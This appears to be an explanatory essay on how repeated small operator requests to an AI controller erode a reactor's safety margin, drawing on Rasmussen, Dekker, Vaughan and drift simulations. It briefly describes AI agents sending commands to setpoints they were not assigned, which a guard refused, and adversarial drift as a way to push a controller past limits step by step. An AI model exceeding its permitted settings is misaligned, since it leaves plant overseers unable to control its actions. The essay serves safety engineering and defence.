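# Unintentional drift from operator pressure: how repeated small requests erode safety margins

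## How small requests use up a safety margin

Drift is the loss of a safety margin through many changes, each small enough for people to accept by itself. Accident researchers have traced it in chemical plants, ferries and airlines, usually after something had gone wrong. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker describes operations that move step by step towards the limit of what is safe, and insists that the people involved are normal people doing normal work. Drift now concerns AI as well, because engineers have begun to let AI systems change the settings of industrial equipment.

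An operator runs a process or machine during a shift and gives the controller its instructions. An AI controller is an AI system that adjusts the physical or operational settings of a process according to those instructions. Most of the settings it adjusts are setpoints, which are the values a controller must hold, such as a temperature or a speed.

AI controllers are still mostly experimental. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on a real air-drying plant that several research groups use every day. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built agents that take over some of the operator's work in a simulated chemical plant when equipment fails. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) reports that an earlier project let a language model change values on a spray-coating machine with no safety check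 between the model and the machine's controller.

### Limits, trips and margins

An operating limit is the approved value that a setpoint may not pass in normal work, and it stays the same until someone revises it. A trip is an automatic shutdown, independent of the controller, that acts when a measured value passes a fixed level. The safety margin is the distance between the system's current operating state and the point at which harm begins. It shrinks when the setpoint rises, but it also shrinks when the cooling water warms up or a heat exchanger fouls, even if the setpoint and the limit stay the same.

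Plants fairly often confuse operating limits with safe limits. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* describes the usual scheme. The normal operating zone (100 to 120 °C in the article's example) has an operating limit at each end. Past each operating limit is a response zone, where the operator or the control system brings the process back, and past that is a safe limit. Some processes have a further buffer before the worst can happen, but in many, harm becomes possible at the safe limit itself.

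Federal regulations (eCFR) require US chemical plants to document both their operating limits and their safe limits for variables such as temperature, pressure and flow, along with the consequences of exceeding the safe limits. Auditors still find plants with a single list of "limits" that doesn't distinguish between the two. Other plants point to their alarm settings instead, although engineers choose many of these for product quality rather than safety.

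In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, for example, the reactor normally runs at 335.74 K, about 63 °C. An operator or an agent may request any temperature from 325 to 340 K. At 348 K, a trip that the agents cannot alter stops the heating and starts emergency cooling. Vyas and Mercangöz caution that the permitted range limits what someone may request, but staying inside it does not guarantee that the process stays safe.

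Ogle and Walters (2021) accept in *Writing in the Margins* that processes sometimes exceed their operating limits, and they advise plants to know in advance where a temporary excursion is tolerable.

### Seven requests in one shift

A hypothetical reactor runs a heat-producing reaction at a setpoint of 180 °C, with an operating limit of 195 °C and a trip at 205 °C. The actual temperature swings by up to 6 degrees either side of the setpoint as the feed and cooling vary. At full coolant flow, the reaction runs away at 210 °C, meaning it makes heat faster than the cooling can remove it and the temperature climbs by itself. The safety margin between the setpoint and runaway therefore starts at 30 degrees, and the trip is 25 degrees above the setpoint.

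A batch is late. The operator asks the AI controller to raise the temperature by 3 degrees, because a hotter reaction goes faster, and the controller agrees. An hour later the batch is still late, and the operator asks again. This happens seven times over the shift.

Suppose the controller has only a step check, which compares a requested change only with the current value and allows up to 3 degrees at a time. The last column shows whether a check against the operating limit would have allowed the same setpoint.

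| Request | New setpoint (°C) | Top of a normal swing (°C) | Gap to the trip (degrees) | Step check | Check against the 195 °C limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 180 | 186 | 25 | | |
| 1 | 183 | 189 | 22 | pass | pass |
| 2 | 186 | 192 | 19 | pass | pass |
| 3 | 189 | 195 | 16 | pass | pass |
| 4 | 192 | 198 | 13 | pass | pass |
| 5 | 195 | 201 | 10 | pass | pass |
| 6 | 198 | 204 | 7 | pass | refuse |
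| 7 | 201 | 207 | 4 | pass | refuse |

Every request passes the step check. After the seventh, the gap to the trip is 4 degrees, which is less than a normal temperature swing, so ordinary operation will now shut the reactor down. At full coolant flow, the shutdown should prevent a runaway, since the trip acts at 205 degrees and the runaway begins at 210. The operator still loses the batch that the extra heat was supposed to save. But the plant now relies on its last automatic defence in everyday running, and that defence can fail if a valve doesn't respond to the trip. Vyas and Mercangöz simulate this kind of failure. In their simulation, the protective logic signals the hydrogen vent to open fully, but a fault in the vent keeps the gas from escaping at the required rate.

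A check against the operating limit does better because it stops the sixth request. By then, though, the earlier requests have already used up the 15 degrees between 180 and 195, without anyone deciding to use all 15.

If temperature is the only concern, it is reasonable to use the 15 degrees. Someone approved 195, and a reactor set to 195 stays 4 degrees below the trip even at the top of a swing. But this reasoning holds only while the rest of the plant is in the condition the approver had in mind, and a change to the cooling is enough to alter that condition.

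Closer attention to the wording of the requests would not have helped, because "three degrees more" is the same sentence at 180 °C and at 198 °C. Taukoor and colleagues prove that if a command is safe in one state of the machine and unsafe in another, a decision rule that receives only the command must be wrong in one of them, since it gives the same answer in both. Guessing at random does no better, because it also gets one of the two right on average.

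They then tested four language models on fifteen such pairs. Without the machine's state, none of the models could reliably tell the safe case from the unsafe one, even when given the safety rules. With the state added, the models got between 0 and 13 of the 15 pairs right, so the information is necessary, but some models still fail to use it. Detecting drift also requires the setpoint's history. The current setpoint is enough to check a request against the operating limit, but it does not show that the setpoint was 18 degrees lower that morning.

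The arithmetic has a simple general form. If the margin at the start is M, and the controller accepts n steps of size d, the margin left is

M − nd.

For the invented reactor, the remaining margin to the runaway point is 30 − 7 × 3 = 9 degrees. With M = 25, the same formula gives a gap of 4 degrees to the trip. If normal swings have size s, trouble starts when M − nd falls to s, before it reaches zero. This is why an ordinary swing can first set off the trip after the seventh request.

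A step check limits the size of each change, d, but not the number of changes, n, so it does not limit the total. Tightening the limit from 3 degrees to 1 slows the drift, because the operator then needs twenty-one requests to reach 201 degrees instead of seven. Step checks are also useful for other things, such as catching a typing error that would send the reactor to 280.

A little evidence comes from a working plant, where the guard on Joo and Kim's air-drying system checked both the size of each change and the sum of the changes. It refused ten commands on those two grounds, nine of them for breaking the limit on the sum. A check on the size of each change alone would have let those nine through. The split depends on how tightly the researchers set each limit, and the agents were pursuing a goal without an operator asking for more.

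The formula counts every degree equally, but in a reactor each added degree is riskier than the last. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a rough rule that a reaction's heat output doubles with every 10 °C rise. By that rule, each 3-degree step multiplies the heat output by about 1.23, and seven steps multiply it by about 4.3. The seventh step adds roughly three and a half times as much heat as the first, although the operator used the same words to request both.

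The table does not show why the operator made these requests. The reason was a late batch, which makes this benign drift, the kind people produce while trying to do their work well. Someone who wanted the reactor to run away could have sent the same seven requests at the same hours. That would be adversarial drift, which a person produces on purpose to cause harm. The two differ only in intent. The temperatures, the gap to the trip and the result of each check can be identical, so a controller that tracks the remaining margin protects the plant in both cases without having to guess the operator's intent.

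### When a second setting moves the point of harm

In a real reactor, reducing the coolant lowers the runaway point, which has been fixed at 210 °C so far. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a digest of lessons from chemical accidents, explains that as the temperature rises, heat removal by the cooling increases linearly while heat production by the reaction increases exponentially. Past a certain temperature the cooling can no longer keep up, and a runaway begins. Less coolant weakens the cooling at every temperature, so the reaction overtakes it at a lower one.

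In the invented reactor, each 5% cut in coolant flow lowers the runaway point by 3 degrees. In a real reactor, the relation would be a curve that someone would have to measure. Coolant flow has its own operating limit, which allows cuts of up to 20%. Another unit needs cooling water that day, so the operator asks three times for a 5% cut. Together, the cuts lower the runaway point by 9 degrees, to 201 °C.

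Small requests that keep both settings within their limits can still, in combination, allow a runaway. With the temperature setpoint at its limit of 195 and the flow down by 15%, a normal swing takes the reactor to 201, where the runaway begins, and the trip does not act until 205. Adding the flow cuts to the margin formula gives M − nd − me, where m is the number of cuts and e is the degrees of margin each one removes. That leaves 30 − 15 − 9 = 6 degrees, the size of one normal swing.

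The trip setting is now wrong, although no one has changed it. Two cuts in flow lower the runaway point to 204, below the trip at 205, and would do so even if the setpoint had stayed at 180 all day. For nuclear reactors, US regulations in the eCFR require a trip setting at which automatic action corrects the situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit. A fixed setting that meets this requirement under one set of conditions can fail it under another.

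Some plants deal with this by letting the trip level move. On the Westinghouse-designed reactors described in the NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-52* (1991), a warning from the US nuclear regulator, circuits continuously recalculate one trip level from the coolant temperature, the distribution of neutrons in the core and the pressure. The level should fall as the coolant gets hotter. In July 1991 engineers at the McGuire station found that an amplifier reached its maximum output at about 597 °F (314 °C), so the trip level stopped falling above that temperature, though the circuit was supposed to work up to 630 °F (332 °C). The fault had been there since 1983, when the plant rescaled the circuit for a new type of fuel. Recalculation is the right approach when settings interact, but the calculation can also be wrong and has to be checked.

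Someone else often controls the second setting. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, points out that in a system with several layers of defence, the boundary of safe behaviour for one person depends on which defences other people have already breached. The operator who raises the temperature and the one who slightly reduces the coolant may work on different shifts or in different control rooms, and each can be well inside their own limits. HSE therefore advises plants to define temperature, cooling conditions and the time over which ingredients are added, all as part of what keeps a reaction safe.

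It is also natural for an AI controller to try to change the second setting. Joo and Kim allowed their agents to change one setpoint per run and did not tell them which. Fifteen commands went to other setpoints. Eleven of those were for the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with the supply air, so the agents had good reason to try it. The guard refused because that setpoint was not on the list for the run. This rule is blunt, but it also means the guard does not need to calculate how the two settings interact.

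### Why the sum seldom corrects itself

Drift would be a smaller problem if operators asked for less as often as they asked for more. If each of the seven requests were equally likely to raise or lower the setpoint by 3 degrees, the setpoint would on average end where it began, and a typical shift would finish about 8 degrees higher or lower. All seven requests would be increases in one shift out of 128, on average. If four in five requests were for increases, the setpoint would climb an average of 12.6 degrees over seven requests, despite the occasional decrease. That average climb grows in proportion to the number of requests, whereas the random scatter grows only with the square root of that number.

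Rasmussen compares the day-to-day variation in how people do their jobs to the random movement of gas molecules. The variation would otherwise be aimless, but cost and effort both favour the same direction, so it becomes a steady migration towards the boundary.

Operators rarely ask to turn a reactor's temperature back down. Running it hotter helps them by the end of the shift, whereas turning it down reduces output and has no benefit that anyone will notice. Once the late batch is out, nobody has an immediate need for the old setting.

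Corrections can happen when a goal has both an upper and a lower limit. In one of Joo and Kim's runs, the agent had to bring the dew point of the air, a measure of its moisture, into a set range. It raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% without an operator asking when the dew point neared the upper part of the range. Requests such as "finish sooner" and "use less coolant" set no such limit on how far to go.

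The other reason the sum goes uncorrected is that people and simple checks measure each change from the latest value, as if it were the first. At 195 °C, the sixth request looks like a change of 3 degrees, but it puts the temperature 18 degrees above the original 180 °C. Dekker observes the same pattern in organisations, where each departure from the original norm that goes well becomes the basis for the next one.

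To prevent this, the controller needs a reference value, which is an approved starting value (here 180 °C) that no request can change. The controller measures total change from this value. A deviation budget also requires a reference value, because it caps the total distance from that value in a given period.

### From one shift to many years

The seven requests fit into a single shift. Drift on this scale involves few people, often just one operator and one controller, and can be reversed by restoring the setpoint. Joo and Kim's software restored the original setpoint after every run, then read the value back from the plant to confirm it. A control room that did the same would start each morning at 180.

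Drift over months or years works differently. Different people, who may never meet, tend to write down and approve the changes, and the standard itself shifts. Dekker's example is the screw mechanism that tilts the tail of the MD-80 airliner and its predecessor, the DC-9. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. At Alaska Airlines the interval was 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 the task moved to a card that called for grease every eight months, with no limit in flight hours, which came to about 2,550 hours given how much the airline flew. Between 1985 and 1996 no single extension added more than about 60% to the previous interval, but the last interval was more than eight times the shortest one originally recommended.

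The short kind becomes the long kind at the handover. The evening operator finds the reactor running well at 195 and has no reason to think of 180 as the proper value. After a month, the log has thirty days at 195 without an incident. Brooker (2014) quotes the safety researcher Richard Cook on how people with such a record start to see the margin as too cautious, with space they could use. So an engineer revises the procedure to match how the plant runs, and 195 becomes the normal setpoint.

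If the engineer also keeps the old rule of setting the operating limit 15 °C above the normal temperature, the new limit is 210 °C, at which this reactor goes into thermal runaway even with full coolant flow. An AI controller that takes its reference value from the current procedure would load 195 °C the next morning and report a total change of zero.

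## Why ordinary work pushes towards the limit

The operator who asks for three more degrees, the colleague who trims the coolant and the engineer who rewrites the procedure all have good reasons, and none of them wants a smaller margin. Jens Rasmussen worked on this problem for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, where researchers began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants. When they compared their designs with accident records, they found they also had to study the operators, then the people who plan the operators' work, and eventually managers and lawmakers. The model Rasmussen published in 1997 describes the pressures that all these people share.

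### Three boundaries and two slopes

Any job leaves people some freedom in how they do it. Rasmussen pictures that freedom as a space with three edges. The business fails economically past one edge, the workload is more than people will accept past another, and the work is no longer safe past the third. People choose for themselves within that space, and Rasmussen lists workload, cost, the risk of failure and the joy of exploration among the factors that guide them.

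Two slopes, or gradients, cross this space. Managers create a cost gradient when they press for efficiency. Workers find an effort gradient themselves, because doing a task every day teaches them which parts are tiresome. Both gradients lead away from economic failure and overload, and so towards the safety boundary. In the invented reactor, a higher temperature gets the late batch out for the manager and spares the operator an evening of rescheduling.

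People can find shortcuts through everyday variation, without looking for them. One shift runs slightly hot because a valve sticks, or a new colleague does two steps in reverse order, and people repeat whatever turns out to save time or trouble. Rasmussen concludes that a systematic migration towards the safety boundary is "very likely", a tendency that some workplaces may resist.

Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, applied the model to hospitals. They point out that only an accident shows unambiguously where the safety boundary is. Organisations therefore work with a substitute, the marginal boundary, which is the limit their people treat as acceptable. A painful and well-publicised accident usually moves this limit inwards in one step. In long quiet periods it creeps outwards, because people sometimes cross it without an accident.

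A system's safety depends as much on how far it can suddenly move as on how close it is to the limit. "Going solid" is nuclear-plant slang for a boiler filling completely with liquid water and abruptly becoming hard to control. Cook and Rasmussen use it for a hospital with every bed full, where a small delay on one ward affects all the others. In one case, staff routinely began operations before an intensive-care bed was free, expecting one to open up in time. This worked whenever the bed came free, but then the patient who was due to leave intensive care got worse, and the team had to cancel an operation on someone already under anaesthetic.

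### Why lost defences go unseen

Dangerous plants have several layers of defence, so that one failure does not cause an accident. Rasmussen argues that this also hides the damage, because when someone breaches one layer, the others hold and nothing visible happens. Under steady cost pressure, the layers tend to decay one after another.

An example with invented numbers shows how hard this decay can be to detect. Suppose a plant has three independent defences, each of which fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it, and the plant needs them ten times a year. All three fail together about once in 100,000 years. If the staff let one defence lapse, accidents happen about once in 1,000 years, and nobody could detect the difference by counting accidents over a working life. If they let two lapse, accidents happen about once in ten years, and several years without one would still be normal.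 Rasmussen notes that risk calculations for nuclear plants assume that staff will check each defence separately during operation. Without those checks, a long record without accidents is weak evidence of how many defences still work.

Rasmussen's example is the Zeebrügge disaster of March 1987, in which the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. His diagram of the causes has two main branches. One concerns the ship's stability, which the shipyard reduced by adding equipment, truck companies by habitually overloading, and passenger managers by letting too many people aboard. The other concerns docking, where managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrügge, the berths there and at Calais shaped how crews docked, and the crew worked under time pressure using unsafe rules of thumb.

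These people worked in different departments and made their decisions at different times. Extra weight is less dangerous on a ship that leaves harbour with its doors shut, and a hurried departure is less dangerous on a ship with stability to spare. Someone who knew about only one of these risks could reasonably think it acceptable. To judge it properly, they would have needed to know how much safety margin the other departments had already given up.

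Rasmussen goes further and argues that if the final error had been prevented, another would very likely have triggered the accident later. A single capsizing is not enough evidence to confirm this. A warning light for the doors would have prevented the accident from happening this way, but it would have left the overloading and the hurry unchanged. Rasmussen interprets the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl in the same way, but these cases also ended in accidents, so they cannot show how often the same pressures do not cause one.

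### When breaking a rule is reasonable

Demanding stricter obedience is unlikely to solve the problem. According to Rasmussen, people practically never follow rules and instructions to the letter, because whoever writes a rule usually has one task in mind and cannot foresee the conditions in which someone will carry it out, while the worker has several tasks going at once. Civil servants can disrupt their own office by working exactly to rule. Even in nuclear plants, researchers have repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions in ways that look quite rational given the workload and the time available.

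*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes the same thing among aircraft mechanics. They may have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with many faults for its next flight, far from base and without the right part or tool. Supervisors take a mechanic's signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, while mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite these obstacles. Mechanics keep unofficial notes and teach each other what works. Their superiors value the ones who get the most done, without acknowledging how they do it.

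Some evidence supports following the rules. A study for an aircraft manufacturer named pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker replies that safe flights may contain just as many deviations, in which case counting them only in accidents proves little. The reply is sound, but it does not show that deviations are harmless. Researchers would have to count deviations on safe flights too and compare the rates to show that.

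Following a procedure can also be the wrong choice. In 1998 the crew of a passenger jet near Halifax, Nova Scotia, smelled burning and then reported smoke. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early, while the captain wanted to go through the checklists. The fire grew and all 229 people aboard died. Neither pilot could know how bad the fire was or whether a faster descent would work. Dekker calls this a double bind, because after a failure people blame a crew for inflexibility if it followed the procedure and for disobedience if it didn't.

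In a control room, too, operators can make the same request for different reasons. An operator who asks for three more degrees because today's feed is cold may be correcting for something that whoever wrote the procedure never considered. On another day, the same operator asks for them because a batch is late. Skilled adjustments keep the plant running but also use up its safety margin, and a crew that has seen many good adjustments has some reason to trust the next one. Dekker advises studying the gap between procedure and practice and training people to judge when to adapt, but admits that it is still unclear how to train that judgement.

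### Practical drift, normalization of deviance and drift into failure

In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Headquarters in Europe responded with new rules in documents several inches thick. But almost two years of investigation had found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook, an army officer and organisational researcher, concludes that everyone had behaved much as theory would predict. He calls the cause practical drift, the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure.

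Rasmussen's migration starts with pressure from cost and effort, and Snook adds a source of pressure in the rules themselves. The people who write the rules plan for the worst case, in which different groups must coordinate closely, but most days don't require that. So each group adapts the rules to its own work. This goes well for a long time, which helps explain why loose practice can seem harmless. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes this period ending when a sudden change calls for close coordination again and the groups can no longer manage it.

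Automation can drift in the same way. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes an aircraft under automated control on the runway. To fit in more traffic on large runways in clear, dry weather, staff might let the automation disengage later or let the aircraft stray further from its intended track. Either change breaks a condition of the safety case, the documented argument that the system was safe enough to use. As long as traffic improves and nothing goes wrong, people do not see the change as a violation.

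The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how the safety standard itself shifted before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had documented erosion of the rocket boosters' O-ring seals on earlier flights. As *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) retells Vaughan's account, each successful flight with such damage made the next case more acceptable, until people regarded the damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

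*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) contrasts unintentional drift with the "amoral calculator", a decision-maker who knowingly weighs the gain from breaking a safety rule against the risk before breaking it. Heavier penalties could deter a calculator, but they would have little effect on people who believe they are already complying.

Both ideas apply to the invented reactor. Running it at 195 °C while the procedure still specifies 180 °C is practical drift, and once the crew think of 195 °C as the proper temperature, they have normalized the deviance.

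Dekker's account of drift into failure covers the longest period and the most people. Scarcity and competition affect whole industries, including the bodies that are supposed to keep them safe. At Alaska Airlines, the intervals between maintenance tasks grew under a network of committees that included manufacturers and regulators, so some of the people responsible for preventing the drift contributed to it.

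Dekker also argues that in very safe industries, accidents follow normal work rather than a series of reported incidents. This can be reconciled with Cook and Rasmussen's description of near misses as crossings of the marginal boundary that prompt immediate efforts to get back, because a crossing counts as a near miss only while the boundary stays where it was. Once the boundary has gradually moved outwards, people treat the same event as normal work and don't report it.

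### Simulating the drift

Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's diagram, which has no equations, into a simulation. They first presented it at a system dynamics conference in 2017 as *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* and published it in *Cognition, Technology & Work* in 2021. Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) explain how the simulation works and extend it to shipping companies in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*.

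The simulation represents an organisation's way of working as an operating point on a vertical scale, where higher is safer. Safety pressure pushes the point up, and efficiency pressure, which in Morrison and Wears's version includes workload, pushes it down. Temporary excursions also lower the point, and an accident happens when one of them passes the true safety boundary.

If an excursion crosses only the marginal boundary, safety pressure jumps and pushes the operating point back up, restoring some of the margin. But the organisation has also learned that the lower position did no harm, so the marginal boundary moves down. The operating point is now further from that boundary, and safety pressure weakens. After a spell of cheaper operation without an accident, the organisation also comes to expect lower costs, so the efficiency boundary moves down and efficiency pressure grows. Quiet periods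 therefore make an accident more likely, because an excursion of a size that was once harmless now starts from a lower point.

The reactor, with invented numbers, roughly illustrates the loop. The crew starts with an informal limit of 190 °C. From time to time the temperature peaks 4 degrees above the current limit. Nothing happens, so the crew moves its limit halfway to the new peak. The limit rises by 2 degrees each time and reaches 202 °C after six peaks. The seventh peak, at 206 °C, sets off the trip at 205 °C. If the crew had kept its limit at 190 °C, the seventh peak would have been 194 °C, the same as the first.

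Nizar and colleagues treated workload as a separate force because overworked seafarers take shortcuts that managers ashore never hear about. They then compared managers who see only part of each excursion with managers who see all of it. They ran each version 100 times for each length of time.

| Simulated period | Average accidents, managers see part | Average accidents, managers see all | Reduction |
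|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35% |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 | 41% |
| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 | 42% |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 | 41% |

The runs vary enough that the one-year difference could be chance, but the differences in longer runs are much too large for that. With a partial view, the average rises from 0.40 accidents in a one-year run to 0.87 a year over fifteen years, and with the full view it rises from 0.26 to 0.52. Accidents are rarer with the full view in both short and long runs, but the rate still roughly doubles as the simulated company moves away from its starting position.

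These results depend on values that Nizar and colleagues assumed without data from real ships, so the 41% is not a forecast for any company. The simulated managers also act on everything they see, which real managers may not do. The simulation does show that Rasmussen's verbal account is consistent, because these few feedback loops are enough to produce drift even when no one is careless or malicious.

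### Rasmussen's remedies

Rasmussen expects people to adapt to a larger safety margin, the most obvious protection, until they have used it up. He gives radar and anti-lock brakes as possible examples. Cook and Rasmussen expect the same of new information technology in hospitals. They cite a "law of stretched systems", by which people soon use any improvement to push the system back to full capacity.

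The result can be less safe than the original. Suppose better cooling raises the reactor's runaway point from 210 to 220 °C, and operators respond by running it at 190 instead of 180. The margin is still 30 degrees. But by HSE's rule of thumb the reaction now produces twice as much heat, so if the cooling fails, the temperature climbs faster and the crew has less time. Rasmussen warns that an improvement may reduce safety if it narrows the zone in which people can recover or makes the loss of control more abrupt. Extra margin still helps while it lasts, and keeping the operating limit where it is can make it last longer.

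Safety campaigns push back against the pressure to cut cost and effort. Rasmussen objects that this push lasts only as long as the campaign, while the pressures of the work never stop. Cook and Rasmussen add that it is especially hard to keep up when a system seems to be running well, as drifting systems usually do.

Rasmussen prefers to identify the boundary of safe operation explicitly, make it visible to the people doing the work, and let them learn to cope near it. This could even be more efficient, since running close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a huge margin that people then erode unpredictably. The ship simulation gives this some support, although its managers saw their own crews' behaviour more clearly, while the boundary stayed hidden.

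A visible boundary might also invite people to run right up to it, since nothing in Rasmussen's model makes the cost and effort gradients stop there. Cook and Rasmussen's description of "high reliability" organisations, such as those in commercial aviation and nuclear power, suggests that limits on movement are also necessary. People there share an accurate picture of where they are operating, but they also keep their marginal boundaries relatively fixed and deliberately restrict how far operations can move. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that because the migration is predictable, designers can prevent it, or staff can detect it with indicators that change before an accident happens.

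Someone also has to know where the boundary is. Rasmussen thought risk analysis could find it for well-structured systems such as power and process plants, but in 1997 he considered this an open research problem for less structured work. A chemical reactor is therefore one of the easier cases, provided that the display shows the plant's current state. As Rasmussen puts it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." For the invented reactor, a useful display would calculate the remaining margin from both temperature and coolant flow, because less coolant lowers the temperature at which the reaction runs away.

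## Why the people involved do not notice

Cost and effort explain why an operator asks for three more degrees, but not how a competent crew who can see the temperature on a screen can let the total reach 15 degrees without anyone remarking on it. Psychologists have studied several habits of judgement that could account for this, though mostly outside control rooms. The evidence includes millions of observations in hospitals, but also a well-known paper that one of its own authors no longer believes.

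### The shifting baseline

People tend to compare a change with the recent past, so their baseline shifts with each change. In the invented reactor, normal swings also make a small change harder to notice. At a setpoint of 180 °C, readings range from 174 to 186, and after the first request they range from 177 to 189. Three quarters of the new range overlaps with the old one, so a typical reading after the change looks like one from before it. The same is true of every later request if the operator compares readings only with those from the previous hour. The difference is obvious when compared with the start of the shift. After the fourth request, at 192 °C, the lowest reading is as high as the highest one that morning.

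The best experiment on how people judge gradual trends used climate data rather than control rooms. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues looked for a way around the "boiling frog" effect, in which people fail to react to slow warming. They cite a survey in which many Floridians could not detect temperature increases over five years.

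The researchers recruited 799 people online and analysed the answers of 766. Everyone read about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. One group then saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made 18 pairs of these graphs, with equally strong trends within each pair. On a scale of 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, against 6.6 for those who saw temperatures, a modest difference of 0.40 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The lake group also gave a higher rating for how much the temperature had changed, though it had seen no temperatures. A second experiment with records from five real lakes gave a similar result, 7.8 against 6.7.

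A further experiment suggests why. The researchers asked people whether they could see a point where the data departed sharply from the usual pattern. Neither kind of graph had such a point, because the trend was steady. Yet 73% of those who saw freeze data reported one, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, and people who reported one also rated the impact higher.

Liu and colleagues then built a statistical model that looks for a sudden change at each year i in the record:

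P(change at i | data) ∝ P(data | change at i) × P(change at i).

The first term on the right measures how well the data fit one average before year i and a different average after it. In the temperature data, ordinary year-to-year scatter can account for much of a slow rise, so no single year stands out. Scatter can account for less of the change in the freeze data, and the model's probabilities concentrate around particular years. When the researchers set the assumed scatter in the temperatures too low, the probabilities for the temperature data also became more concentrated around particular years.

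An operator who regards a 12-degree spread as normal could overlook a 3-degree step for the same reason. This is an inference, because participants in the experiments weren't running a plant, and they saw eighty years of data at once, whereas an operator sees the change hour by hour. The yes-or-no data made a stronger impression, but there was no correct rating to compare the answers with, so the experiment can't show that 6.6 was too low.

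A yes-or-no display might show each hour whether the reactor's temperature had passed 195 °C. It would read "no" through the first three requests and "yes" after the fourth, when a normal swing reaches 198 °C. A crew would probably notice that change. But the display would give no warning while the first 9 degrees of margin disappeared, and then it would make a gradual change look sudden. Liu and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of data together where possible. They also don't know whether yes-or-no data still makes a stronger impression after people have seen it many times, which matters for an indicator that a crew sees every day.

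### Gradual and sudden worsening

If people's baselines shift, they should tolerate a slow decline more readily than a sudden one of the same size. The usual citation for this is *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), which describes four laboratory studies where participants had the job of catching cheating. The paper reports that they criticised it less often when it grew gradually than when it appeared abruptly.

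The paper is no longer good evidence. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors record where the data in their joint papers came from, Max Bazerman reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies. He never had access to the raw data and does not have the data needed to reproduce the results. In February 2025 he added that a direct replication of a representative study had failed to confirm the original findings, and he withdrew his support for the paper's claims. One failed replication doesn't prove that gradual and sudden worsening have the same effect on observers, but the claim that they differ now needs other evidence.

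A later study offers little evidence of a slippery slope. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020) asked financial controllers and executive MBA students whether they would misreport earnings in a hypothetical company. Some participants first decided about a minor rule violation involving marketing items, which was meant to create the slippery slope. Participants were willing to misreport for a chief financial officer who was kind to employees and relaxed about earnings, whether or not the minor violation came first.

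Auditors then evaluated decisions made under the same conditions, and the slippery slope made no difference to their judgement. The gradual approach could have lulled some suspicion while the minor violation raised it as a warning, so that the two effects cancelled out. The auditors estimated a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer had a harsh manner, although the executives had been willing to misreport for the kind officer.

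Neither study closely resembles the reactor case. Both concern dishonesty, and one small violation followed by a serious one is a different pattern from the reactor's seven equal steps. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) instead examines people's own conduct, and explains escalating misbehaviour by moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that the usual moral standards don't apply. That explanation doesn't fit an operator who sincerely believes that three more degrees are safe, because that operator has nothing to excuse.

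Drift can happen without this effect, because a step check approves all seven requests regardless of the observers' psychology. The maintenance records at Alaska Airlines show people accepting one extension after another, but they can't show whether the same people would have refused a single jump to the final interval, which is the comparison that matters here.

### Near misses that reassure

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, found that near misses often reinforce a shifting baseline, when they ought to correct it by showing people how little margin they have left.

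In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and considerably higher in both cases than after a failure. So people judged the decisions by how they turned out and gave the manager credit for luck.

In a second set of studies, participants ran a simulated operation day by day, with estimates of possible damage to its vehicle's wheels. Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement shows that both groups read the same failure data, but only one group's version ended with a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

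Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the participants felt less at risk after close calls without necessarily lowering the probability they assigned to a failure. An operator could therefore quote the same odds of a shutdown as yesterday and still feel more comfortable asking for another three degrees. Dillon and Tinsley also considered whether participants were sensibly lowering their estimate of the danger, since something that has survived several close calls may be sturdier than people thought. They speculate that the feeling of risk comes from association and the probability estimate from following rules.

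A near miss should change the crew's judgment of a new setpoint far more than a quiet shift does, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the crew thinks the setpoint is equally likely to be sound or poor. The temperature comes within a degree of the trip point in one shift out of 100 if the setpoint is sound, and in one out of ten if it is poor. The crew's estimate that the setpoint is poor should fall from 50% to 48% after a quiet shift, but rise to 91% after a near miss. Someone who counts the near miss as a quiet shift will lower their estimate when they should raise it.

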